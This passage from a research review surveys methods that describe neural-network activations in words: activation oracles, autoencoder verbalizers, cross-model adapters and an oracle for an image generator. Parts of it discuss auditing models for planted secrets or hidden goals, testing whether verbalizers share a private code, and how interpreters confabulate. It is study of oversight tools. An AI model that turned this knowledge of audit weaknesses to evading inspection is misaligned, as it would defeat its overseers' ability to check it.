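where bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$. Suppose an oracle gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which half are right, and 40 answers with 30% confidence, of which 30% are right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.24$. The other property is how well the score ranks answers. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect.

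| Source of the confidence score | Answers correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice among the 20 secret words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

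The ranges cover the four oracles. The confidence scores that oracles wrote down were not useful. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on practically every sample, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right. The answers became informative when the researchers offered five labels and looked at the probability of each, even though "very high" was nearly always the most likely.

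Forced choice worked best because it removes competition from irrelevant words. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.50, "moon" 0.06, "gold" 0.02 and the other eighteen candidates 0.02 in total. It wrongly writes "secret". If the researchers score only the twenty candidates, "moon" ranks first with a confidence of $0.06/0.10 = 0.6$. In the actual experiments, almost every wrong free-text answer named none of the twenty words, and many were generic words such as "secret" or "password". On those same samples, forced choice found the right word in a third to a half of cases, compared with the one in twenty expected from guessing.

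A wrong or empty answer from an oracle is poor evidence that the target doesn't represent something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* confirms experimentally that an oracle can fail to report a concept that a probe still finds.

An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list of twenty candidates. For this situation, the researchers recommend measuring agreement among sampled answers, which requires answering each question twenty times. As few as five known secrets are enough to adjust this measure's average confidence to match accuracy, but an auditor may not have even those. High agreement can also come from a bias in the oracle, such as always naming the most typical answer. The secret-word task provides little evidence of how often that would happen with a goal nobody planted.

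### Recovering the text before answering

Another response to false answers is to use separate models to read the activation and answer the question. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026), one model reconstructs the source text from an activation without receiving any question. A second, frozen model then answers from the reconstruction alone. A person can read the reconstruction and see what the answer is based on.

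The first model initially learns ordinary reconstruction, which treats every word as equally important. To make it favour content that matters, the researchers sample eight reconstructions of each activation and score them with

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

$G$ measures how well another model can answer a question about the gist of the text, and $D$ measures how well it can answer one about a detail. $A$ is an F1 score for proper nouns and numbers. If the source mentions "Anna", "Kowalski" and "54" and the reconstruction has "Anna", "Novak" and "54", precision, recall and $A$ are all two-thirds. Training then raises the probability of high-scoring reconstructions relative to low-scoring ones. Zhao and colleagues call the method AVPO.

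When Llama 3.1 8B described its own activations, four rounds of this training raised the average of the gist and detail scores from 0.46 to 0.61. The average was between 0.42 and 0.49 for the interpreters trained to answer questions directly. The same language model supplied the training rewards and graded this test, which may inflate AVPO's score.

The researchers also tested it, with a different grader, on 250 one-sentence summaries of clinical notes. Each gave a patient's name, age, sex, complaint and one finding.

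| | Right name | Invented name | Age within two years | Right sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three interpreters trained to answer questions | 0.01–0.09 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.32–0.39 | 0.99–1.00 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Answering model with no text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Preference training didn't cause the large drop in invented names, since the rate was already 0.06 before that training. The bottom row suggests that the rate fell because the answering model gives no name when it has no text to find one in, whereas the other interpreters had learned always to give an answer. Teaching an oracle to decline might have much the same effect. AVPO hardly ever recovered the right name either, so it mostly replaced false answers with missing ones, which is an improvement for many uses.

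The preference training had drawbacks. It left AVPO no better on the patient's sex than a model with no text at all. It also made reconstructions more repetitive. The share in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 1% to 28% on Llama, and to 56% on a larger Mistral model.

More fundamentally, AVPO is designed to recover the source text. Zhao and colleagues score every answer against that text, so "faithful" in their title means faithful to the target's input. If the target inferred something the text doesn't contain, such as a suspected diagnosis, the training would penalise a reconstruction that named it. The method could help someone who has the activations without the text, but it does not address Li and colleagues' objection that an interpreter may reveal nothing beyond that text.

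### False claims in autoencoder descriptions

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the target's internal states without being asked a question, so its descriptions contain whatever claims the verbalizer makes. Many of these claims are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the false ones confabulations and studied the easiest kind to check, those about the text the target was reading. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted each claim, rated its specificity and checked it against the document.

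False claims about the text were common at the start of reinforcement learning, and their rate stayed roughly flat. Broad claims were more reliable than narrow ones. For a passage about Korean history, the NLA correctly identified the subject as historical records of the Joseon dynasty but incorrectly reported a mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most false claims were similarly wrong in detail but related to the subject, which makes them harder to notice than random errors.

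The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text separately and found that claims which recurred across several descriptions were more likely to be true. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the ten descriptions are not independent. The same verbalizer wrote all of them from activations that share much of their content, so it can make the same mistake several times.

The reconstructor may provide another way to check a claim. If the claim corresponds to something in the activation, deleting it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. In individual texts the pattern was too noisy to rely on. The researchers acknowledge a puzzle in this result. If true claims improve the reconstruction more, training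 should gradually have reduced the rate of false claims, but it didn't. Perhaps one wrong name changes the rebuilt vector too little to affect the reward much.

To test whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, the researchers rewrote descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each made it only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. These changes would have broken a code based on exact wording or word order. Summarising the descriptions in a few sentences, or rewriting them to remove contradictions, harmed reconstruction more, but both also remove information that a reader could have used.

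Paraphrase tests would miss a code that uses one concept to stand for another. If the verbalizer used "umbrella" to mean rivers, the French word for "umbrella" would carry the same hidden meaning. The other checks make widespread use of such a code unlikely, because most claims were at least related to the text, and the SAE components active on the same inputs generally supported the descriptions. The SAE evidence is fairly loose, since components tend to stand for broad concepts while the descriptions make specific claims.

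A reader can check an NLA's claims about the text against the text itself, but can't check its claims about what the target was thinking this way. The researchers say their findings about confabulation don't cover claims about the target's thinking. They speculate that a verbalizer has less opportunity to add its own inferences than a model that can read the whole conversation, because it receives only one activation, but they concede that it could still describe structure that isn't there.

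Descriptions may be less reliable when they are answers to questions. When the same researchers turned NLA verbalizers into question-answering oracles, rewording a question could shift the score by about ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers found such errors harder to recognise than an NLA's, because an oracle can base a plausible answer on the question itself.

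### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld raised an objection to reconstruction that would remain even if descriptions made no false claims about the text. They divide a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that explains what it does. In their example, a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If the explanation instead claimed that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstructed activation.

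They contrast this with an experiment in which other researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A component that seemed to represent Texas became active before the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the component had played no part in the answer, this test would have shown that. A high reconstruction score does not test an explanation in the same way.

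The deletion experiment fits their account. False claims related to the subject contributed more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness. If it measured truth, both kinds should be equally useless. But the deleted claims were all about the text, so the experiment provides no evidence about explanations.

NLAs allow the kind of test Šekrst and Geld want. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference between them to Claude's own activation. About half the time, Claude then changed its rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house". Replacing Claude's activation with the one rebuilt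 from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a different layer. The researchers recognised that the edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan.

Šekrst and Geld accept that editing a description can change behaviour, but argue that "mouse" merely points to another region of activation space, and that a false description pointing to the same place would get an equally high reconstruction score. We think they are right about the score, and their criticism applies to anyone who treats a high FVE as proof that a description is true. It applies less to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who in practice use NLAs to generate hypotheses and then test them by other means. Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend editing descriptions as an easy way to test such hypotheses.

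They still worry that such tests are least available where people most need them, as in a commercial model suspected of having a hidden objective, where nobody knows the right answer. Even then, steering can show that a state affects what the model does. It is much harder to show that "intention" describes the state better than, say, "memory of a similar story", because both descriptions may predict the same change in behaviour.

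### Controls for a sound study

A target with a known false belief would make a good test case. Suppose researchers fine-tune a copy of a model until it treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, and leave the interpreter untouched. They run the target on "Parliament met in the Australian capital" and ask the interpreter which city Parliament met in. The interpreter will say "Sydney" if it reads the target's belief, but "Canberra" if it recovers the text and uses its own knowledge. The researchers would still need several comparisons before they could trust the result.

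- They should give the interpreter's underlying model the text and the question with no activations. If it does as well as the interpreter, as in Li and colleagues' first experiment, the test does not require access to the target.
- They should repeat the test with activations from the original model, which should change the answer back to "Canberra". Li and colleagues recommend questions on which the target and interpreter would disagree. The reverse case is just as important: an interpreter that has learned a fact should not attribute it to a target that hasn't.
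- They should measure guessing by injecting no activation, or one from an unrelated prompt, and allow every method the same number of attempts. Patchscopes scored 24% on favourite sports in the shuffled PersonaQA, and Li and colleagues suspect that it owed this to having many attempts at a question with few likely answers.
- They should find out by other means whether the information is present, using a probe where there are enough examples. They should also try several layers. In Torrielli and colleagues' layer tests, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle found the secret word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the target and 41% of the time from three-quarters of the way through.
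- They should vary the wording of the question and include some questions that the activation cannot answer. The results should give the rate of false claims and of refusals to answer, since a method can reduce one by increasing the other. For NLAs, Šekrst and Geld want claims that identify a state reported separately from claims that explain it.
- They should change the state and predict the effect in advance. If the activation really represents Sydney as the capital, pushing it towards Canberra should change what the target goes on to write about where parliament sits, and a push of the same size in a random direction should not.

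## Does the method work on other models and other kinds of network?

A trained interpreter can describe the activations of models closely related to the one it was trained on, but it has not yet done so for an unrelated model without further training. The training procedure has transferred better than any single interpreter, and in 2026 researchers used it to describe an image generator's activations. Each new kind of network has required new components, new questions and a new way to determine the correct answers.

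### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) seem to work on close relatives of the model they were trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on an original model works on lightly fine-tuned versions with little loss in the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Anthropic's oracles similarly found secrets in fine-tuned models after training only on the originals.

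That result mostly concerns what the two models have in common. An NLA could miss a secret added by fine-tuning with almost no drop in FVE, so a small drop doesn't show that its descriptions mention what changed. The same paper therefore also uses the NLA to describe the difference between activations, and looks for the tokens where these descriptions best reveal what fine-tuning did.

### Reading a model from another family

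Li and colleagues trained Ministral 8B to answer questions from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using Pan and colleagues' data and method. Activations in both models are lists of 4,096 numbers, so Llama's can be fed into Ministral without conversion. The table gives the share of correct answers on the six kinds of fact described earlier.

| Fact | Llama reads Llama, average of layers 1–15 | Llama reads Llama, layer 15 | Ministral reads Llama, layer 15 |
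|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The paper compares Ministral's results at layer 15 with Llama's average over fifteen layers. Using layer 15 for both makes little difference, with Llama averaging 0.61 and Ministral 0.08. Ministral did best on sports, where a few common answers make guessing easier. It failed because it had not learned to read Llama's activations, not because it lacked knowledge. When it had the text, it answered 68% of these questions correctly.

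The researchers also tried Patchscopes across the two families, using a trained linear mapping from one model's activations to the other's. Accuracy averaged 0.08, but Patchscopes with the same layer settings scored only 0.12 when Llama read its own activations. That baseline is so low that we can learn almost nothing about the difference between families from this comparison.

Costarelli and colleagues had reported a more favourable result in 2024, when phi-2 detected lies from Llama's activations with about 75% accuracy after training on sentiment data. The two findings are compatible, because a yes-or-no question about lying needs only one broad signal and guessing is right half the time, whereas naming a currency means picking out one fact among many. The lie-detection result was also fragile. The researchers averaged only two training runs per setting, and an interpreter trained on all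 four of their datasets did about ten points worse than one trained on sentiment alone.

Phi-2's lists have 2,560 numbers and Llama's have 4,096, but the researchers don't explain in their description of the method how they matched the two lengths. They repeated the experiment with a third model, InternLM2.5-7B, and again found that training on multilingual reviews helped. But the paper is unclear about whether InternLM was the interpreter or the target, so it is hard to say what the repeat adds.

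### An adapter for each target

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports much better results at reading activations across model families. Its system puts a small trained network, called an adapter, between the target and the interpreter. The adapter turns one activation into several vectors that the interpreter can process as if they were words. Training has two stages.

1. The researchers freeze the interpreter and train the adapter until the interpreter can reproduce the target's text, up to the token that the activation came from. This stage uses 469,000 examples.
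2. They train the adapter together with a LoRA add-on to the interpreter, on 950,000 questions and answers about such texts.

The researchers mostly used Qwen3-4B as the interpreter. It did about as well on activations from Llama 3.1 8B as interpreters built from Llama itself. The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer.

| Interpreter of Llama 3.1 8B | Score |
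|---|---|
| Llama, with an adapter | 0.379 |
| Llama, trained with Pan and colleagues' method | 0.370 |
| Qwen3-4B, with an adapter | 0.369 |
| Llama, trained as an Activation Oracle | 0.362 |
| Qwen3-4B, with a new adapter and a LoRA trained on Qwen's own activations | 0.346 |
| Llama, untrained (SelfIE) | −0.136 |

With a separate adapter for each target, Qwen3-4B scored 0.354 and 0.355 when interpreting two Gemma models and 0.377 when interpreting Yi-1.5-34B, which is more than eight times its size. Using a small interpreter for a large target also saves computing time. One pass through both training stages took 14 processor-hours with a 4-billion-parameter interpreter, compared with 34 when a 12-billion-parameter target interpreted itself, and the validation loss differed by only 0.059.

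The second-last row of the table shows the closest anyone has come to a universal interpreter. The researchers kept everything the interpreter had learned from reading Qwen's activations and trained only a new adapter for Llama. The score fell only a little, so the skill of answering questions about activations seems to transfer between targets. The adapter, which translates a target's activations for the interpreter, does not transfer, so the system needs a separate one for every target and every layer. "Universal" in the paper's title refers to reusing the interpreter.

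The researchers checked whether the answers depended on the activations. An interpreter with its LoRA but no adapter still did fairly well on classification questions, so it could often get the label right using only the question and patterns learned in training. It did much worse on specific facts and on the gist of a text, which shows that the adapter was supplying information about the input. It is unclear whether the adapter supplied anything else, because all the questions concern the text, and the first stage of training consists of recovering that text. Li and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier interpreters.

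It isn't clear why this system succeeded where Ministral failed. The adapter, the first training stage and the larger dataset could each have helped, and the two papers used different tests. Removing the first stage lowered the scores in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, but no experiment has started from the failed Ministral setup and changed one thing at a time.

Larger interpreters were mostly better at describing Llama's internal states. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.323 and Qwen3-14B 0.388. The paper's text says that the 8-billion-parameter interpreter did worse than the 4-billion one on every measure of its answers, but the paper's table shows the 8-billion one scoring slightly lower on one measure and higher on the other three.

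### Do models explain themselves better?

If each interpreter has to learn its target's activations, the target itself should have an advantage in explaining them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training several models to explain the same target. They used three types of explanation and took the correct answers for each from an established interpretability technique.

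- **Feature descriptions.** The explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and has to say what kind of text excites it. If the direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". For training, the researchers used directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that already had machine-written labels.
- **Activation patching.** The target completes "Paris is the capital of", but with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
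- **Input ablation.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

| Test | Target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SAE directions, scored by a judge | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Whole activations, scored by simulation | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 21.1 (Qwen3-8B) |
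| Differences between activations, scored by simulation | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 | 12.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Activation patching, exactly right | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Input ablation, exactly right | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

All scores are out of 100, but the scoring methods differ, so scores can only be compared within a row. The simulation scores follow the same idea as OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 neurons. Llama and Qwen each scored higher than the other at explaining their own internal states, so it is unlikely that one was simply the better explainer.

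The explainers trained only on SAE directions. Qwen came close to Llama on new SAE directions but got less than half of Llama's score on whole activations. It also did worse on these than the untrained SelfIE, which scored 43.3 when the researchers kept the best of five attempts. An interpreter from another family may therefore look adequate on data like its training data but fail on the broader task it was meant for.

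The researchers describe the advantage as "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself. They also propose that an explainer does well when its activations resemble the target's, and their results point to this simpler cause. Similarity counted for more than size in these tests. Llama 3, an earlier version, explained Llama 3.1 as well as Llama 3.1 did. The far larger Llama 3.1 70B did badly on whole activations, scoring 12.6, when its connection to the target started from random values, but it scored 33.8 when the researchers had first trained that connection to match the two models' activations on ordinary text.

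An explainer model also needs less labelled data when it is similar to the model it explains. With 1,024 labelled directions per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores at explaining itself. Qwen, explaining Llama, reached only between 24% and 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

Input ablation is weaker evidence that the explainer can read activations, because the explainer gets only the text of the question. Qwen could do well by working out what it would answer without the hint. An untrained copy of Qwen is presumably swayed by the same hints, so it would predict Qwen's behaviour well without describing Qwen's internal states. The patching test partly avoids this problem, since the explainer also receives the replacement activation.

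A copy of the target is usually the most accurate interpreter, but because it shares the target's knowledge, it is also the one for which it is hardest to tell whether an answer comes from the target's internal states or from the interpreter's own knowledge. A less accurate interpreter from another model family may be worth training as a check, because its knowledge differs from the target's, and adapters now make this practical.

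### An image generator

The most thorough test outside language used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model that generates images from text prompts. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to interpret its activations and called the result a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO).

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, here over 28 steps. At step 6 the picture is still blurred, but much of its content may already be determined. The researchers tested whether an interpreter could predict what the finished picture would show.

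The target's activations have to be converted before a language model can take them as input. At each step, the target divides the picture into a 32-by-32 grid and computes a list of 1,536 numbers for each of the 1,024 cells. Llama takes lists of 4,096 numbers, and training with a thousand placeholders per question would take a lot of compute. The researchers therefore trained a projector, a small convolutional network with filters like those in the digit classifier, to shrink the grid in stages.

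| Stage | Grid | Numbers per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the target | 32 × 32 | 1,536 |
| After the first layer | 32 × 32 | 768 |
| After one reduction | 16 × 16 | 768 |
| After a second reduction | 8 × 8 | 768 |
| Sent to Llama | 64 placeholders | 4,096 |

Each placeholder roughly stands for one sixty-fourth of the picture, so the interpreter keeps a coarse layout, which was hard to recover from the digit study's string of letters. The projector's output is rescaled to the same length as the placeholder's starting vector and replaces it. The researchers trained only the projector for the first 1,000 steps, because its output is meaningless at the start and Llama might otherwise have learned to ignore the placeholders.

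The training data came from 500,000 prompts, each used to generate one picture. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model that can process images, wrote about five questions and answers per picture, or 2.5 million in total. Two in five questions are about things the prompt states, such as what a person is repairing when the prompt mentions someone repairing a bicycle. The rest are about things the prompt leaves open. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question was what colour the letter is, and the answer was dark green.

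The questions about unstated details are more interesting because recovering the prompt isn't enough to answer them. The correct answers come from the finished picture, which the target had not yet produced when the researchers recorded its activations. These labels therefore describe what the target went on to do, whereas the labels in the digit study described the input.

#### Accuracy and controls

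The researchers tested the oracle on 1,000 new pictures with 3,000 questions of each type. They compared it with a vision-language model, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, which received the target's current estimate of the finished picture. They also ran the oracle with no activations, and with activations from the wrong picture. These are the percentages of correct answers at step 6, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash:

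| | Stated in the prompt | Not stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Oracle with another picture's activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Vision-language model | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Oracle | 55.3 | 66.6 |

The oracle was clearly using the activations. It scored higher on unstated details, but those questions were also easier to guess, so the higher score doesn't show that it read those details more easily. The researchers had discarded questions that a language model could answer without seeing the prompt or picture, but they filtered questions about the prompt more strictly. The correct activations closed 43% of the gap between the score with the wrong activations and a perfect score on stated details, and 47% on unstated ones.

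Language models that received the prompt answered roughly 80 to 90% of questions about it correctly, which was better than the oracle. But the oracle beat them at every step tested on questions about details the prompt didn't state, even when the comparison model had both the prompt and the current estimate of the picture. Li and colleagues had asked for this control in language models, and the oracle passed it here.

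The comparison with the vision-language model is less fair. The oracle trained on 2.5 million questions in the same style, while the vision-language model had no special training and had to interpret blurred pictures. The researchers correctly conclude that activations contain information the vision-language model cannot readily recover from the picture. But they would need to train a vision-language model on such pictures with the same questions to show that the information is missing from the blurred picture.

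Accuracy on unstated details rose in later steps, at different rates for different subjects. Accuracy on lighting, viewpoint and the arrangement of objects improved little after step 6, which suggests that these are set early in the target. Colours, textures, clothing and the exact identity of objects became much easier to read later. The researchers point out that a low early score is ambiguous, since the detail might not yet be determined or the oracle might be unable to read it.

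The researchers trained a separate oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21, and each oracle was less accurate on steps further from the one it was trained on. Training each one took about nine days on one A100 processor. The researchers tested only one image generator, with one training run per step, so nobody knows how much the results would vary.

#### Using the oracle to change pictures

An interpreter might answer correctly by using some accidental pattern in the activations. To test for this, Yamamoto and colleagues altered the target until the oracle gave a different answer, then checked whether the picture had changed in the same way. They trained a LoRA on the image generator to minimise

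$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(\ell(a_n^+) - \ell(a_n^-))}\big)$$

where $\ell(a_n^+)$ is the average log-probability per token that the oracle gives to a desired answer, such as "Pencil", and $\ell(a_n^-)$ is the same for an undesired one, such as "Photography". If these are −0.5 and −1.5, the term is 0.31. If they are the other way round, it is 1.31. A second term keeps the oracle's other answers about the picture, such as its main subject, close to what they were.

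The researchers did this for eight attributes, including watercolour style, rain and evening light. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the vision-language model in place of the oracle, and also tested Concept Sliders, an existing method that trains an adjustment from pairs of prompts. Any method can succeed by changing the whole picture, so they limited the average change, using a measure of visual difference called DreamSim. Another model judged whether the new picture had the attribute.

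| Largest average change allowed | Vision-language model | Concept Sliders | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| 0.4 | 0.273 | 0.566 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.758 | 0.812 |

The oracle's lead over Concept Sliders is largest at the tightest limit, where it did best on seven of the eight attributes. Some of that lead may come from the researchers trying six strengths for the oracle but only four, spaced more widely, for Concept Sliders. When none of a method's strengths gave an improvement within the limit, they scored the unaltered picture instead. This happened to Concept Sliders on pencil sketches, where an intermediate strength might have done better. The researchers also chose the best strength using the same 32 prompts they used for the final scores, though they did this for every method.

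Even allowing for that, the experiment is good evidence that the oracle responds to something the target uses. If the oracle had relied on an accidental pattern, the optimisation would probably have changed its answers without giving the pictures the attribute. Few interpreters of language models have passed a comparable test.

A second experiment used the oracle to find which parts of the generator matter for an attribute. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a red door and a blue door. They estimated how much each of 1,375 components (mostly attention heads) moved the oracle's answer from one to the other. Then they replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components in one generation with those from the other. Replacing four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases, compared with 33% for components chosen through the vision-language model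 and 8% for random ones. With 32 components, the figures were 86%, 60% and 13%. The oracle's advantage was mostly in style and wetness, while on door colour and main subject, components chosen with the vision-language model often did as well.

Yamamoto and colleagues also describe a reader that Dahary and colleagues developed at about the same time. It uses the activations at the generator's text tokens instead of its image tokens, and its questions are about pictures of a single person. Dahary and colleagues also found much information about the finished picture at early steps, using 150,000 questions from only 2,000 prompts. Because two groups got similar results with different designs, the finding is less likely to depend on one projector or dataset.

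### Reading a vision encoder without new training

Some networks already include an interpreter. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns an image into activations, and a language model has learned to answer questions from them. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use this connection to label SAE components in the encoder.

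They give the encoder a plain white image, add one component's direction to its activations at every position, and ask the language model what the image shows. Since the image is blank, anything specific in the answer should come from the added direction. The usual method, which MILAN uses, works from the images that activate a component most.

Steering avoids one fault of the usual method, which can describe an object the top images share when the component responds to something else. In one example, the images that most strongly activated a component showed birds on branches, and the usual method described it as a bird perched among blossoms. Steering produced a description of thin, intertwined branches with small berries, and the component seems to have responded to the background rather than the bird. The researchers often found this pattern when they examined 300 components on which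 the two methods differed most.

Steering was otherwise less accurate than the usual method. The researchers generated pictures from each description and checked whether they excited the component more than random photographs did. For the encoder in Gemma 3, they did so 68% of the time with steering and 72 or 79% with the usual method, depending on how the images were marked. Combining the two methods, by adding the direction while showing the images that most excited the component, raised the rate to 79 or 84%. Random directions of the same length gave much worse descriptions, so the language model was not just inventing plausible objects. Descriptions also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

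The interpreter was not trained to describe SAE components, so using it takes little compute. But it can interpret the encoder this way only because training connected the encoder to a language model. A classifier without that connection would need a trained one, as in DeViL, the 2023 system that described image models' activations.

### What has to be rebuilt for a new network

Robotics is a natural next step, because the models that control robots now often contain a language model. These robot models take camera images and an instruction, and output movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) records residual-stream activations in two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, to study how they process instructions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) takes activations from the middle of such a model and passes them through the model's own output stage to estimate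 the movement. This resembles the lens methods for language models, and it doesn't answer questions about the activations.

No one seems to have yet trained an interpreter to describe the activations of a robot or protein model in words, though someone may have built one under a different name. The robotics row in the table below is therefore our own suggestion.

| Target | Connection to the interpreter | Questions | Source of correct answers | Important controls |
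|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model the interpreter was copied from | None needed | About the text or the target's behaviour | Labels, nearby text, the target's responses | The text alone |
| A language model from another family | An adapter for each target and layer | Mostly reusable | Mostly reusable | No activations, and facts that only one model knows |
| An image generator | A projector that shrinks the grid, and a new oracle for distant steps | About the finished picture | The finished picture | The prompt alone, another picture's activations, the unfinished picture |
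| A vision encoder inside a vision-language model | Already trained | What a component represents | Images that excite the component | Random directions |
| A robot controller | A projector for activations over time | What the robot will do, and why | Recorded movements | The same scene with a different instruction |

The source of correct answers is likely to be harder to replace than the connection. In the diffusion oracle, the projector made up 15% of the weights the researchers trained, while the 2.5 million questions and answers depended on a commercial model that could describe any picture. No comparable model can reliably identify a protein's functions, so those answers would have to come from laboratory measurements or curated databases. Medical networks have a similar problem with diagnoses.

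Recorded robot movements are easy to collect, and an interpreter could learn from them to predict that the robot reached for a cup. But the recordings don't show whether it did so because of the instruction or because the cup was the nearest object. An interpreter trained to recover the instruction could report a goal the robot isn't pursuing, because an instruction can be present in the activations without determining the movement. Researchers could distinguish these cases by giving the robot different instructions in the same scene. If the movement stays the same while the interpreter reports a new goal, the interpreter is describing the instruction and not what the robot is doing.

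## What could it do in medical imaging?

A network that detects stomach cancer in endoscopic images may rely on visual features that doctors don't know about. In the introduction to *Neurons to Words*, Puglisi and colleagues suggest that describing such features in words could help researchers identify biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or its likely course), understand how the disease progresses, and perhaps target treatment better. They ran no medical experiments, and their interpreters described only handwritten digits and synthetic shapes.

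The network they had in mind dates from 2018. According to *A New Dawn for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, Hirasawa and colleagues trained it on 13,584 endoscopic images and tested it on 2,296 images from 69 cases. It found 71 of the 77 cancers (92.2%). This is a good detection rate, but it isn't evidence that the network uses anything unfamiliar.

A network that outperforms doctors would be a more promising target. The same review mentions one by Wu and colleagues that was 92.5% accurate, compared with 89.7% for expert endoscopists. Both found cancers at almost the same rate (94% and 93.9%), so the network did better by raising fewer false alarms. But it might have done so only by applying familiar criteria more consistently than people do.

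Researchers hoped to find biomarkers this way before the AAAI paper. In *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021) sorted interpretability methods into nine kinds and expected that such methods could reveal new imaging biomarkers. In one of the nine, "language description", a network writes a justification alongside its diagnosis. They warned that this requires extra annotation and that the network may repeat sentences from its training data.

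### Describing a scan or describing a network

Models that write about medical images have since become much better. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model that learned from nearly a million brain-imaging studies and can write full radiology reports and answer questions about them. These tasks are different from interpreting a diagnostic network.

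Suppose a classifier mistakes a harmless ulcer for cancer because of a bright reflection from the endoscope's lamp. Given the same image, a good report generator would write "benign ulcer". A faithful interpreter would write that the classifier had detected a bright spot and treated it as a sign of cancer. The report would be more useful for treating the patient, but only the interpreter's description would help someone find the fault in the classifier. Neuro-VL also writes a reasoning trace, which its developers call auditable. But the trace is part of the model's output, so reading it cannot show whether it matches the model's activations.

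No one seems to have published an interpreter trained on a medical network's activations, at least in recent preprints. One may exist in a clinical journal or inside a company. In most of the closest related work, researchers try to name individual neurons or sparse autoencoder (SAE) components.

### Naming the parts of a medical network

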